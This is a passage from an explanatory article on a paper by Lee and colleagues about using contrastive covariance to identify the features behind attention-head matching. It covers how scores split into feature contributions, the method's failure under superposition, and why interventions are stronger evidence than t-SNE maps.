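A score is a sum, so it can also be split into parts. If a query's order component contributes 3 to a score of 9, its word component 4.5 and the remainder 1.5, the two features account for five sixths of the score. In the one prompt that Lee and colleagues show in detail, the word contributed more to the head's scores than order did, though this may be because the word feature has more dimensions. When the features overlap, their shares also depend on which one is taken out first.

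The paper repeats the interventions from both the category and box experiments on Qwen3 4B Instruct. It presents these results only as appendix charts, without discussion, so the evidence for Llama is easier to assess.

### What the method needs and where it fails

Contrastive covariance can identify a feature that produces a match, estimate how many dimensions it has, and test whether changing it moves attention. This test can't be done on a t-SNE map, because a direction on the map doesn't correspond to any fixed direction among the keys.

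The main limitation is that the researcher has to know what to look for. If matching and non-matching keys also differ in some other way, such as their position in the text, the method may mix the two differences. The chosen feature may also not be the unit the model uses. In the artificial task, heads with enough room split each feature into its independent parts.

When a head had too few dimensions to keep both features separate, it compressed them into shared directions, which is called superposition. The method then no longer recovered the correct ranks, and changing one feature could affect the other. Lee and colleagues leave open how often this happens in real models.

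The directions also depend partly on how training happened to scale the head. ΔC has the same exact rank in two equivalent versions of a head, but its singular values can differ, so the 99% rule could give the two versions different ranks.

A t-SNE map can help you choose a feature to test. If a BERT head's map forms a spiral ordered by position, for example, you could pair each query with the key of the next token as a match, and with keys at other positions as non-matches. If swapping the resulting directions between two keys moved the attention, that would be much stronger evidence than the spiral.
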